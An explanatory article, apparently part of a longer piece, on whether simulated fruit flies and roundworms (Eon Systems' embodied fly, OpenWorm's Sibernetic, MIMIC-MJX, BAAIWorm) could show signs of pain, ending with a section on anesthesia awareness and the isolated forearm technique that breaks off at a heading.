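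Rolling would be the most informative pain behavior to look for in an emulated larva. Such an emulation is a realistic project because Michael Winding and colleagues published a wiring map of the larval brain, which has about 3,000 neurons, in 2023. Most simulated larvae were built to study crawling. *Modelling the mechanics of exploration in larval Drosophila* (Jane Loveless, Konstantinos Lagogiannis and Barbara Webb, 2019) simulates a chain of masses and springs that crawls and bends on a flat surface. The chain cannot roll because it cannot bend up and down. Loveless and colleagues later developed a mathematical theory of larval movement that covers twisting and rolling, but the theory describes body shapes statistically and does not provide a body that a brain model could control.

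A simulated larva that rolls looks feasible. A real larva has eleven segments in its thorax and abdomen. Connecting them would take ten joints, and two hinges at each joint would give 20 degrees of freedom, far fewer than the adult fly has. The harder parts would be making the body soft enough to grip the floor along its length and connecting the muscles around each segment to the right motor neurons.

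### In place of a grimace

An adult fly can move its antennae, proboscis and neck, but it cannot narrow its eyes or bulge its cheeks. No one has validated a scale for measuring pain from the movements it can make, so scoring the angle of its antennae as a grimace would be guesswork. Grooming bias and escape temperature are better measures because researchers have tested both in injured insects.

Neither shows whether harm is unpleasant to the insect. Some researchers hope the rodent grimace shows this for rodents, while insect researchers study the question by giving insects choices. In 2022, Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55 °C. The bees avoided the heated feeders when both held equally sweet sugar water, but accepted the heat more often when the unheated feeders held weaker sugar water. They chose using colors they had learned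 to associate with the feeders, so they weren't just reacting by reflex to touching something hot.

A simulated fly needs only a simple body for this test, because it just has to walk to one feeder or the other. The controller is more of a problem. Wang-Chen and colleagues have already made NeuroMechFly walk to an attractive odor while avoiding two unpleasant ones. Their controller multiplied the attractive and unpleasant odors by weights of opposite sign and steered by the sum. If heat were added to the sum with a negative weight, the simulated fly would trade heat against sugar as the bees did, but only because an engineer had chosen the weights. The result would be evidence about an emulated brain only if the trade-off came from the brain model's own connections.

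## Eon Systems' fly: a brain model connected to a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of the NeuroMechFly body walking through a virtual sandpit while a model of a fruit fly's brain determined what it did next. The fly follows taste cues towards some slices of banana, stops to wipe dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it a "real uploaded animal". Unlike the rats that copy recordings, this fly has a controller that takes input from a brain model, so a pain sign could in principle begin in wiring copied from a real animal's brain. Whether the sign could reach the legs depends on how the brain model connects to the body, which Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes.

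### The brain model

Most of the parts already existed. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, published the brain model with colleagues in 2024. They based it on the FlyWire connectome, a map of the neurons and synapses in an adult female fly's brain. Eon Systems says the model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The map has 139,255 neurons, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique of the project. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives over 125,000, probably from an earlier version of the map.

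Each model neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Excitatory input raises its voltage, inhibitory input lowers it, and the voltage drifts back to rest in between. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. The effect of one neuron's spike on another is

w = k × s × n

where n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, and k is one constant for the whole brain. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, and Shiu's team found k by trial and error. If k were 0.3 millivolts and a neuron needed 7 to fire, it would take 24 excitatory synapses active at nearly the same moment.

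Eon Systems acknowledges that its model largely lacks hunger, arousal, hormones and learning. The model therefore could not become more sensitive to heat over several days, as flies with an injured leg nerve did in Khuong's experiments. It also could not put feeding ahead of responding to an injury, as Gibbons and colleagues suspect live insects do.

A second published model predicts activity in the fly's visual system and passes it to the brain model. Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects behavior. The video shows a fly beside a cloud of flickering neurons. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), those neurons belong to the visual model, so the flickering would not show how the brain model reacts to harm.

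### From dust to grooming

Antennal grooming shows how the loop works:

1. Virtual dust builds up on the fly.
2. The program responds by activating touch neurons in Johnston's organ, a sensor inside the antenna.
3. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads along the wiring to a few antennal descending neurons. In live flies, these neurons are enough to set off grooming.
4. The program reads the activity of the descending neurons and turns it into a command to groom.
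5. A ready-made controller moves the front legs over the antennae for 15 milliseconds.
6. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the program passes the new readings to the brain model.

The fly's wiring matters only in the third step. For the second step, the developers had to decide how strongly dust excites the touch neurons, and for the fourth, how much a descending neuron changes the movement. Eon Systems says it chose such values by hand and somewhat arbitrarily. The fifth step depends on controllers that imitate real flies. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes imitation learning. Both could be true, since motion imitation usually relies on reinforcement learning.

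The 15-millisecond step limits what the fly can do quickly. A descending neuron that fires 100 times a second produces one or two spikes in each step, so its apparent rate jumps between 67 and 133 spikes per second. The program could average over several steps, but it would react more slowly. A touch just after an exchange takes almost 15 milliseconds to reach the brain model. The push of an escape jump lasts only about 7 milliseconds, so the brain model could start a jump but not adjust it. Eon says the step may be too slow for some behaviors.

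### A few neurons out of more than a thousand

Two descending neuron types, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly. A third, oDN1, sets its forward speed, and aDN1 triggers grooming. For feeding, the program reads MN9, a proboscis motor neuron. Eon Systems has experimented with a few others, including the giant fiber, a neuron involved in escape. A live fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, so even ten would be less than 1% of them. Many descending neurons also work by recruiting others.

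Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which are enough to predict the car's path without simulating the engine. The comparison works for walking towards a banana but badly for pain, because a driver can turn or stop the car but can't take the weight off one wheel. To limp, the fly would need a command for a single leg, and the steering and speed signals don't contain one. Even if the brain model's other descending neurons fired in exactly the pattern that makes a live fly keep its weight off a leg, the body would still walk normally. The third hypothetical rat's builders likewise left the relevant neurons unconnected.

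In a live fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the details of leg movement, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, and Eon's fly has none of them. Andregg lists this as a caveat. He explains that the FlyWire team did not scan the fly's body, so Eon could not trace its motor neurons and instead used what scientists know about descending neurons to connect the brain to the body.

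### Where a harmful stimulus would stop

If an experimenter touched the simulated fly's left middle foot with a hot probe, the brain model would receive no signal from the contact. The physics engine doesn't simulate temperature, so it would register at most the force of the probe. The senses that Eon Systems describes are taste, smell, antennal touch and vision, with no input for heat or injury.

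Sensory neurons from the legs mostly end in the nerve cord, and other neurons relay their signals through the neck to the brain. To add the input through a foot, a modeler would need a temperature sensor there, and would also have to find where the relay neurons end in the brain map and know which of them carry signals of harm. The antennae would be easier, because live flies have temperature-sensing neurons in their antennae, and the antennal nerves run straight to the brain. But those neurons also respond to harmless warmth, so activating them would not necessarily imitate a burn.

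Even if the signal did reach the brain, there would still be the second gap, at the output. Eon's own example is an object rushing towards the fly. Activating the visual neurons that detect such an object excites the neurons that trigger escape in the brain model, but Eon has "not yet implemented escape behavior in the body", so the brain model's activity would show the start of an escape while the body did not react. (The same post lists escape among the control handles, presumably meaning the neurons and not a finished movement.)

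| Stimulus | Input to the brain model | Response in the brain model | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust on the antennae | Antennal touch neurons | Grooming neurons fire | Groom |
| Sugar on a leg or the proboscis | Taste neurons | Proboscis motor neuron fires | Eat |
| Object rushing towards the fly | Visual neurons | Escape neurons fire | No escape movement |
| Burn on an antenna | None for heat | None | Groom, if the user activates the touch neurons |
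| Burned or crushed foot | None | None | Walk on |

The burned-antenna experiment on bumblebees wouldn't work in Eon's fly, though it is the most tempting one to try because the fly already grooms. The experiment compares a burn with a harmless touch, and in Eon's fly both would have to enter through the same touch neurons, so the two conditions would be identical.

In the last row, the simulated fly would keep walking because no information about its foot had reached its brain, so its resemblance to Eisemann's insects with crushed feet would be misleading.

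The program can activate bitter taste neurons as well as sweet ones, and bitterness is the closest it has to an unpleasant input. A fly that refused bitter food would be showing aversion to a taste rather than an injury.

### Whether it is a brain emulation

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the whole brain, because the body's controllers already produce walking, grooming and feeding. If the script made the fly groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar, and otherwise walk, the video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, calls this the "puppet effect" and adds that the controllers would smooth noisy or badly timed signals into normal steps.

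Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a simulated fly walk by connecting its body to a model of a worm's nervous system. They used deep reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor neuron activity into commands for the fly's leg muscles. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if Eon connected it to NeuroMechFly in the same way. Eon has put the brain model's code online, but had not released the code that links it to the body when The Decoder covered the launch, so outsiders could not check this.

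The worm experiment is strong evidence that a simulated fly's walking reveals little about its brain model. It is less clear that the same applies to grooming in Eon's fly. Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body until the fly walked, whereas Eon says it set its link by hand. Nobody trained the brain model to send dust signals to the grooming neurons. That route is in the wiring, and Shiu's team had already found it in the model without a body. A randomly wired brain model would probably not use the same route, although the developers knew from experiments on live flies which neurons to stimulate and which to read.

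Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests running the same test with a randomly connected brain. This control could also be used for pain behavior by adding an injury input and a limp, then comparing the real wiring with many shuffled versions. If the fly limped just as readily with shuffled wiring, the limp would come from the link between brain and body or from the controller.

Eon's accuracy figures don't settle whether its fly is a faithful emulation. Andregg claimed 91% "behavior accuracy", but Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, complained that the technical post never explains the figure, according to Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article in The Verge. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* reports a company figure of 95% for how well the virtual neurons' firing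 matches that of a real brain. Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a live fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular, rather than by a score for finishing tasks.

The model uses neurotransmitters that a program inferred from microscope images, and synapse counts in place of connection strengths. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University therefore went too far in objecting that it lacks neurotransmitters and connection strengths, though it is fair to question how good these stand-ins are.

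Eon has copied the fly brain's wiring but hasn't shown that this reproduces the brain's activity, which brain emulation requires. Its staff partly agree. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg stood by his claim but told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that, if so, Shiu's 2024 model was a partial upload even before it had a body.

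### Whether it could feel pain

Andregg wrote of the fly that "We don't know what its experience is" and said the company was working to give it a rich environment. Days later he told The Verge that he and his colleagues think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. But in each case the program activates sensory neurons and the activity spreads, which amounts to detection. Detecting sugar does not imply a felt taste, just as nociception does not imply felt pain, and this fly does not detect harm at all.

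Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Wright that inferring experience from a simulation is "a category error". Anil Seth similarly points out that a simulated rainstorm does not make the computer wet. These arguments would apply equally to a perfect emulation without Eon's shortcuts. Someone who instead thinks the right activity is enough for experience still has reason to doubt that this fly is in pain, because it receives no signals of injury and nobody has shown that its activity is right.

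The fly's calm appearance in the video should not count as evidence either way. The fly has no escape movement, no way to keep weight off an injured leg and no sensory input for burns, so it would look calm whatever its brain model was doing.

### After the nerve cord map

On September 3, 2026, Google and its research partners released a map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. The map includes the nerve cord, which Mineault calls a potential game changer for connecting a brain simulation to a body. A modeler could start a harm signal at the sensory neurons of a leg and follow it to that leg's motor neurons, and the simulated fly might pull its foot away without any help from the brain. However, the standard NeuroMechFly body moves all six legs with actuators at the joints instead of muscles, so the modeler would have to invent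 a rule that turns motor neuron activity into commands for those actuators. The body is also modeled on a female fly rather than a male.

Eon Systems had named the nerve cord as a useful next step in March. Hobbyists took up the new map within days. One program, DesktopFly, puts a fly on the user's screen and combines FlyWire's brain wiring with the new map's route from brain to legs. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) quotes DesktopFly's developer, who describes the senses, joints and behavior as modeled. GeekWeek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* mentions another project with a fear response to a growing object, much like the looming object in Eon's post. Mineault looked at the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, a flexible trained network produces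 most of the behavior.

The demos revived the worry about suffering. A Reddit user compared them to torture, and one developer felt sorry enough for the flies to build them a heaven of flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. Mineault says that virtual fly brains "are not conscious". Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) agrees, partly because a connectome is a map and not a recording of a working brain. That is a weak reason by itself, since these programs do run activity through the map. A better reason, also in the Qubit article, is that the developers invent how sensations enter the network and how activity becomes movement, and their model neurons capture only a fraction of what real ones do. Webb also thinks the flies are unlikely to be sentient, but admits to "moral queasiness" about the demos.

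In the best-known demo, software engineer Alex Wormuth connected the map to the video game Doom. Each frame stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controls the buttons. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how, when a monster hurts the player, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells called PPL101. The pulse is a training signal that discourages mistakes. It bypasses the neurons that detect injury in a live fly, so a flinch after a shot would not be evidence of nociception.

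## OpenWorm and other worm bodies

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons, compared with more than 100,000 in a fruit fly. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, decades before anyone had one for an adult fly, and several groups have since built simulated bodies for the worm. A worm has no legs, face or skeleton, so someone checking an emulated worm for pain would mostly watch how it crawls away from things.

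### How a live worm escapes

A worm that runs head-on into an obstacle backs up quickly and then makes a sharp turn. The review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* calls this turn an omega turn because the body briefly resembles the Greek letter Ω. In the sequence that *Co-transmission of neuropeptides and monoamines choreograph the C. elegans escape response* describes, the worm stops swinging its head from side to side while it reverses. It then swings its head towards its belly and bends so deeply that the head slides along its underside until it points the other way. After the turn, the worm runs forward rapidly.

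The direction in which the worm escapes depends on where it is touched. According to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, at least 46 of the worm's 302 neurons probably detect touch. A light touch on the front half of the body excites three neurons, the ALM pair and AVM, and the worm backs away. A light touch near the tail excites the PLM pair, and the worm crawls forward. Harsh touch involves different cells, including FLP in the head and PVD along the body, whose branches spread out between the muscles and the skin. Activating FLP with light makes the worm reverse, while activating PVD makes it move forward.

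Mohammadi, Rodgers and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral response of Caenorhabditis elegans to localized thermal stimuli*, warmed one-fifth of the worm's body with an infrared laser. Warming the head by a fraction of a degree triggered an escape. With stronger heating, the delay and direction of the escape changed in ways that helped the worm get away. An emulated worm's escape should vary with heat in the same way, and testing for this would be more demanding than testing for a single reversal.

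Worms detect noxious chemicals largely through a pair of neurons near the nose called ASH. *A dual mechanosensory and chemosensory neuron in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Kaplan and Horvitz, 1993) showed that worms use ASH to avoid both highly concentrated solutions and touch on the nose. Activating ASH alone makes a worm reverse.

Several of these neurons respond to more than one kind of harm, and some also respond to harmless things. *Lateral Facilitation between Primary Mechanosensory Neurons Controls Nose Touch Perception* reports that FLP responds to harsh touch on the head, to heat, and, with help from neighboring neurons electrically connected to it, to gentle touch on the nose. Activity in an emulated FLP neuron would therefore not by itself show that the worm had met anything harmful.

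Live worms also don't respond the same way every time. In *Flexible motor sequence generation during stereotyped escape responses*, researchers used light to activate ALM and AVM in worms crawling forward. The worms failed to respond in about 10% of trials. After backing up, some made an omega turn, while others resumed crawling in roughly the original direction. In the neuropeptide study, normal worms made an omega turn after 57% of gentle touches, compared with 37% in mutants lacking the gene *flp-18* (the name is unrelated to the FLP neurons).

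An examiner can use these percentages to decide how many trials to run. If the trials were independent, a normal worm would skip the omega turn five times in a row about 1.5% of the time (0.43⁵). Five touches without a turn would therefore be informative, provided that the simulated body can make the turn, but a single one would mean almost nothing.

An emulation built only from the wiring diagram would probably lack the effects of neuropeptides, signaling chemicals that can act beyond the synapses on the map. The *flp-18* gene codes for some of these chemicals, so a model without them might turn as seldom as the *flp-18* mutants do. It would take about 50 touches to distinguish a turning rate of 37% from one of 57% with reasonable confidence.

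### More than a reflex?

The worm's escape from heat changes with experience, although Mohammadi and colleagues call it reflexive. According to *Signaling via the FLP-14/FRPR-19 neuropeptide pathway sustains nociceptive response*, the distance a worm backs up depends on the strength of the stimulus and on what the worm has sensed before. Repeated harsh touch weakens the reversal only after more than five touches, and then by only around 20%. Worms are also less likely to reverse if touched while turning, which may help them finish an escape they have already begun.

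Changes like these are weak evidence of feeling. In the 1960s, Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer showed that a cat's leg withdrawal reflex fades with repetition even after its spinal cord has been cut, so a circuit with no connection to the brain can produce this change. A few inhibitory connections from the turning neurons could also make a response depend on what the animal is doing.

Morphine also weakens the worm's withdrawal from noxious stimuli. In *Opiates Modulate Noxious Chemical Nociception through a Complex Monoaminergic/Peptidergic Cascade* (2016), Mills and colleagues traced this effect to a receptor called NPR-17. Worms without the receptor didn't respond to morphine, but they did once the team put a human opioid receptor into two of their sensory neurons. Worms and mammals therefore seem to share some of the chemistry that reduces nociception. This is limited evidence that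 worms feel pain, because morphine works by reducing the neuropeptides that those two neurons release, which would weaken the withdrawal whether or not the worm felt anything.

The most interesting evidence comes from *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans* (2016). Ghosh and colleagues surrounded worms with a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which worms avoid, and put a food odor on the other side. Hungry worms were more likely to cross. This resembles the trade-off that bumblebees make between heat and sugar, and anyone who counts that as evidence of pain in bees has to explain why it counts for less in worms.

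Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016) that insects may have experience but roundworms probably don't. They think experience requires a brain that combines its senses into a model of the animal moving through space. A starving worm roams more widely, but unlike an ant, it doesn't seem to search for food in a particular place that it can't currently sense. The worm's wiring is consistent with their view but doesn't settle whether the worm feels pain. FLP connects directly to AVA, AVD and AVE, interneurons that drive reversal, so the route from skin to muscle is only a few cells long and the reversal can happen without pain. That leaves open what the other neurons do with the signal. A rat's withdrawal reflex also takes a short route, through the spinal cord, and its brain receives the signal separately.

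### Sibernetic, a body made of particles

OpenWorm is an open-source project that aims to simulate an entire worm. Its body model runs on an engine called Sibernetic. *Three-dimensional simulation of the Caenorhabditis elegans body and muscle cells* (Palyanov, Khayrulin and Larson, 2018) presents a worm with an elastic outer layer, or cuticle, that holds fluid under pressure and bends when its muscles contract. The current specification, *DD001* (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026), describes about 100,000 particles, of which roughly 50,000 are liquid, 40,000 form the elastic body wall and 10,000 mark the boundaries of the surroundings.

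Sibernetic treats the fluid with a method called smoothed particle hydrodynamics. It estimates the density around each particle by adding up the masses of its neighbors, counting the near ones more heavily:

ρᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ × W(rᵢⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the mass of neighbor j, rᵢⱼ is its distance from particle i, and W is a weight that falls to zero at a fixed radius. If the particles crowd together, the density rises above that of water and the program pushes them apart. It repeats this correction several times in each 20-microsecond step. The goal is to keep the density within 1% of its target.

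Springs connect the elastic particles. A spring of length L and resting length L₀ pulls with a force of k × (L − L₀), and a muscle contracts by raising the stiffness k:

k = k₀ × (1 + activation × strength)

Under this formula, a muscle can pull only where the wall is already stretched, and the pressure inside the worm stretches it. Suppose the pressure stretches a spring from a length of 1 to 1.1. If the muscle doubles the spring's stiffness, the same load stretches it only to 1.05, so the wall shortens. At its resting length, the spring would not pull, however stiff the muscle made it. OpenWorm abandoned an early body made only of masses and springs because crawling needs fluid pressure to work against the muscles.

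The simulated muscles lie in four strips along the body, two on the back and two on the belly. Each strip has 24 units that can contract separately, for a total of 96, compared with 95 of these muscles in a live worm. A live worm crawls on its side, so when the belly muscles shorten at one place and the back muscles at another, its body bends into a wave in the plane of the ground.

The wave moves the worm because its body slides more easily lengthwise than sideways. Take a short piece of the body that lies at an angle θ to the direction of travel while the wave pushes it sideways at speed u. If c₁ is its drag for lengthwise sliding and c₂ its drag for sideways sliding, the ground pushes it along the direction of travel with a force of

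(c₂ − c₁) × u × sin θ × cos θ

If drag is equal in both directions, the force is zero and the worm wriggles on the spot. When the wave travels from head to tail, u and θ change sign together along the body, so every tilted piece pushes the worm forward, and when the wave travels from tail to head, every piece pushes it backward. The worm can therefore reverse with the same joints and muscles by using the muscles in a different order.

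### How well Sibernetic matches live worms

Palyanov and Khayrulin compare the simulated worm with measurements of live worms crawling on a gel and swimming in liquid, where they bend several times as fast.

| Movement | Simulated worm | Live worms |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling speed | 0.13–0.15 mm/s | 0.1–0.3 mm/s |
| Crawling waves per second | 0.36–0.37 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Crawling wavelength | 0.62–0.72 mm | 0.65 mm |
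| Swimming speed | 0.26–0.41 mm/s | 0.29 ± 0.03 mm/s |
| Swimming waves per second | 1.76–1.83 | 1.74 ± 0.16 |
| Swimming wavelength | 0.43–0.47 mm | 0.46 mm |

The match is good, except that the fastest simulated swimming is about 40% above the live average. The project's target is to stay within 15% of measurements from a reference laboratory. All of these numbers describe steady forward movement, which a worm in no danger also makes. The specification also lists omega turns and shortening of the body among the behaviors that the 2018 study validated, but not reversal. An earlier body by Palyanov, Khayrulin and two others moved both forward and backward when the modelers sent rhythmic signals to groups of motor neurons, according to its entry in ModelDB, a database of neural models.

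OpenWorm's *NeuroMechanical Modeling* describes the three-dimensional body and its muscle-driven crawling as "accepted and working". Only the original version of the underlying software, written for a parallel-computing standard called OpenCL, gives validated results. Hardware makers are dropping support for OpenCL, and contributors are rewriting the software for Apple and Nvidia chips. According to the specification, the Apple version does not yet match the original's swimming, and the Nvidia version is little more than a framework.

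These rewrites could make a simulated worm falsely appear calm. In one abandoned attempt, a mismatch in units made the elastic forces about 287 times too weak. Muscles acting on such a body would barely bend it, even after the strongest stimulus. The planned test for such problems in full crawling compares only 15 milliseconds of movement, about half a percent of one crawling wave, so a new version could pass it and still fail to complete a reversal.

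The link from touch to movement is still a plan. OpenWorm's *DD019 Closed Loop Touch Response* proposes that strain in the simulated cuticle should open channels in the touch neurons, which would drive the reversal circuit and then the muscles. To pass the proposed test, a worm crawling forward must start reversing within 1 second of a tap, travel back at least one body length, and crawl forward again within 10 seconds. At the simulated crawling speed, one body length takes about 7 seconds, so the worm could just meet the deadline if it backed up as fast as it goes forward. A tap is a gentle stimulus, and the test doesn't include an omega turn, so a worm could pass without showing any response specific to harm.

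Simulating heat is further away, because Sibernetic doesn't model temperature. OpenWorm lists thermal gradients for the same later phase as the touch loop. OpenWorm (2026) published a roadmap in February that names more than 20 design documents, but only the one for the body had appeared on the project's site, and the rest were in draft. According to OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project has more work than its people can do, and the roles of integration maintainer and validation maintainer, which a touch experiment would need most, are both vacant.

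A modeler can stimulate a worm's sensory neurons directly instead of waiting for simulated skin. *Case study of the touch response* (2022) describes a different whole-worm simulation in which researchers did this with the touch neurons, for gentle and harsh touch at the front and back, and checked whether the worm moved in the right direction. The same shortcut would work for heat, but the modeler would have to decide how strongly a burn excites the FLP neurons.

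### A jointed worm and a soft worm

The worm in MIMIC-MJX, the system in which controllers learn by motion imitation, is much simpler. Zhang and colleagues model it as a chain of 25 segments with 24 joints. It has 95 muscles, with two on the back and two on the belly crossing each joint, except at the tail, where one is missing. The worm can move only in a plane and has 27 degrees of freedom (24 joint angles, two position coordinates and one heading). Since the left and right muscles of each pair bend a joint the same way in this plane, the 95 muscles are equivalent to about 48.

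The ground resists the model's segments more in one direction than in the other, as crawling requires. The training data come from worms moving freely on a plate without food. Zhang and colleagues kept forward crawling, backward crawling and small turns, but left out omega turns because the software that finds a worm's outline in video is unreliable in that pose. This is probably because the outline is hard to follow where the body touches itself.

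BAAIWorm, named after the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is between the two in detail. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), where a model of 136 of the worm's neurons drives a soft body along a zigzag path towards food. Palyanov and Khayrulin describe its body as a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra with 96 muscles that runs in real time at 30 frames per second. It is fast partly because the program applies simple thrust and drag forces to the surface instead of calculating how the fluid flows. In exchange for this speed, it leaves out the changing pressure inside the worm, which Sibernetic simulates.

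The difference in speed matters for counting escapes. Sibernetic simulates 10 seconds in 500,000 steps of 20 microseconds. The new Apple version takes about 2.7 milliseconds to compute each step, so if it used steps of the same length, a 10-second touch trial would take 22 minutes and 50 trials would take most of a day. BAAIWorm could run 50 trials in under ten minutes.

### Reversing and folding

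| | Sibernetic | MIMIC-MJX worm | BAAIWorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Muscles allow it; an earlier body did it | Yes, its controller learned it | Muscles should allow it; main demonstration is forward |
| Omega turn | Yes, according to its specification | Joints may allow it; controller never saw one | Untested |
| Contact between head and belly | Particles push each other apart | None, segments pass through each other | Depends on the user's settings |
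| Input for harmful heat | None | None | None; it senses food |

All three bodies should be able to reverse, because each has separate muscles on the back and the belly along its whole length. Only the MIMIC-MJX worm's published training includes reversal. In the other two, a modeler can test reversal without simulating neurons by activating the muscles in a wave from tail to head.

The omega turn is harder. If the worm bends 180 degrees in a loop with a radius of 100 micrometers, the bend takes up about 314 micrometers of its 1-millimeter body. That is nearly eight of the jointed worm's segments, so each joint in the loop has to turn about 23 degrees. A modeler can compare this angle with the joint limits in the model file. The worm has to bend further to bring its head back along its belly.

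A two-dimensional chain can at least take the shape of an omega turn, although Palyanov and Khayrulin list these turns among the things a two-dimensional worm body cannot do. *Development of equation of motion deciphering locomotion including omega turns* presents ElegansBot, a chain of this kind that reproduces a live worm's path through an omega turn. A reviewer pointed out that this is not very surprising, because the program receives the real worm's changing shape as input, and that the model leaves out the stiffness of the cuticle and the high pressure inside the body. ElegansBot therefore shows that a jointed worm that folds correctly will end up pointing the right way. It does not show whether simulated muscles could fold the body against a stiff, pressurized wall, which Sibernetic is better suited to test.

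The MIMIC-MJX worm's main limitation is its controller, which learned only crawling and small turns because the video software could not trace a coiled worm. Given a command for an omega turn, the controller would probably produce a shallow bend, much as the rat's controller held the rat to the speeds in its recordings. The simulated worm would then respond to touch only by backing up and continuing in roughly the same direction. Live worms do this often enough that the limitation would not be noticeable after one touch, but over 20 touches the complete lack of omega turns would look very unlike a healthy worm.

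If researchers trained the controller on omega turns, they would also need to switch on collisions between segments. Without them, the head could pass through the belly, and a brain model would not receive the touch signals that a live worm presumably gets from sliding along itself.

### The signs that remain

A worm has no legs, so it cannot limp or guard a paw. It could tense its back and belly muscles together, but no one has established that it does so around an injury. It also has no eyelids, ears or cheeks for a grimace scale to score. Writhing and hunching are misleading signs of pain in a worm, because a healthy worm moves by bending its body from side to side and thrashes when it swims.

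An examiner can record whether the simulated worm reverses or speeds up, how far it travels, whether it makes an omega turn, and whether it avoids the place afterwards. Worms also reverse and turn when searching for food, so the examiner needs to know how often the simulated worm does so with no stimulus. If it reversed twice a minute on its own, it would start a reversal in any given second about 3% of the time. Live worms back up in about 90% of trials when researchers activate their gentle touch neurons. A prompt reversal after a touch would therefore be good evidence that the touch had reached the nervous system.

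Backing up would be poor evidence of harm in a simulated worm, because gentle and harsh touch to the head both cause it. In live worms, researchers can separate the two responses by using mutants that cannot sense gentle touch but still respond to a hard prod. In a simulation, they could silence the gentle-touch neurons ALM and AVM, then stimulate FLP as a harsh touch would. If the worm still backs up, the signal has come through neurons that detect harm, but if it backs up only when ALM and AVM are active, it is responding to gentle touch.

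## Paralysed animals and patients: pain without visible movement

Many surgical patients cannot show pain through movement during part of an operation, much like a simulated rat whose body cannot guard a paw. Anesthetists give them a neuromuscular blocking drug to relax the throat for a breathing tube and keep the body still. Normally, a motor neuron releases acetylcholine, which binds to receptors on the muscle and makes it contract. The drug occupies those receptors, so the muscle does not respond when the nerve fires.

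Paralyzing drugs do not cause unconsciousness. In 1947 the anesthesiologist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyze him completely with purified curare. He could not move and needed help to breathe, but he stayed conscious and could still feel pain. Patients therefore need a separate anesthetic, and if it is too weak or wears off too soon, they may be awake and unable to show it.

### The isolated forearm technique

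*General Anesthesia*, a review of what anesthesia reveals about consciousness, describes how anesthetists can keep one of a patient's hands working. They inflate a cuff around the upper arm before injecting the muscle-blocking drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can still squeeze a hand when asked. If the operation doesn't need a muscle-blocking drug, the anesthetist can make the same request without a cuff.

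A squeeze on command is a sign of connected consciousness, meaning awareness of the outside world. A patient who dreams during an operation is also conscious, but not of the surgery. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call the isolated forearm technique the current gold standard for detecting connected consciousness.

Two international studies used the isolated forearm technique just after the breathing tube went in. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues tested patients during routine operations. Earlier research had suggested that up to 37% of patients might respond after a painful stimulus, but only 4.6% did. The responders were 39 years old on average, compared with 51 for the other patients. *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) included only people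 aged 18 to 40.

| | Sanders and colleagues | Lennertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 260 adults | 338 adults aged 18 to 40 |
| Responded | 12 (4.6%) | 37 (11%) |
| Remembered afterwards | None of the 253 questioned | No one remembered the commands; one remembered surgery |

In the second study, 13% of women and 6% of men responded. Patients who received anesthetic continuously until the tube went in had less than half the odds of responding. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) explains that some patients instead get a single dose of anesthetic and then a drug to stop movement. The anesthetic may be wearing off when the tube goes in.

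A hand can also tighten by chance, so Lennertz's team compared how often patients squeezed after commands and after nonsense statements. Thirteen patients squeezed only after the command and four only after the nonsense statement. If all 17 squeezes had been random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred 4.9% of the time, so the command probably made a difference. But if random squeezes were equally common after both, about four of the 13 were also random.

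### How far a squeeze indicates pain

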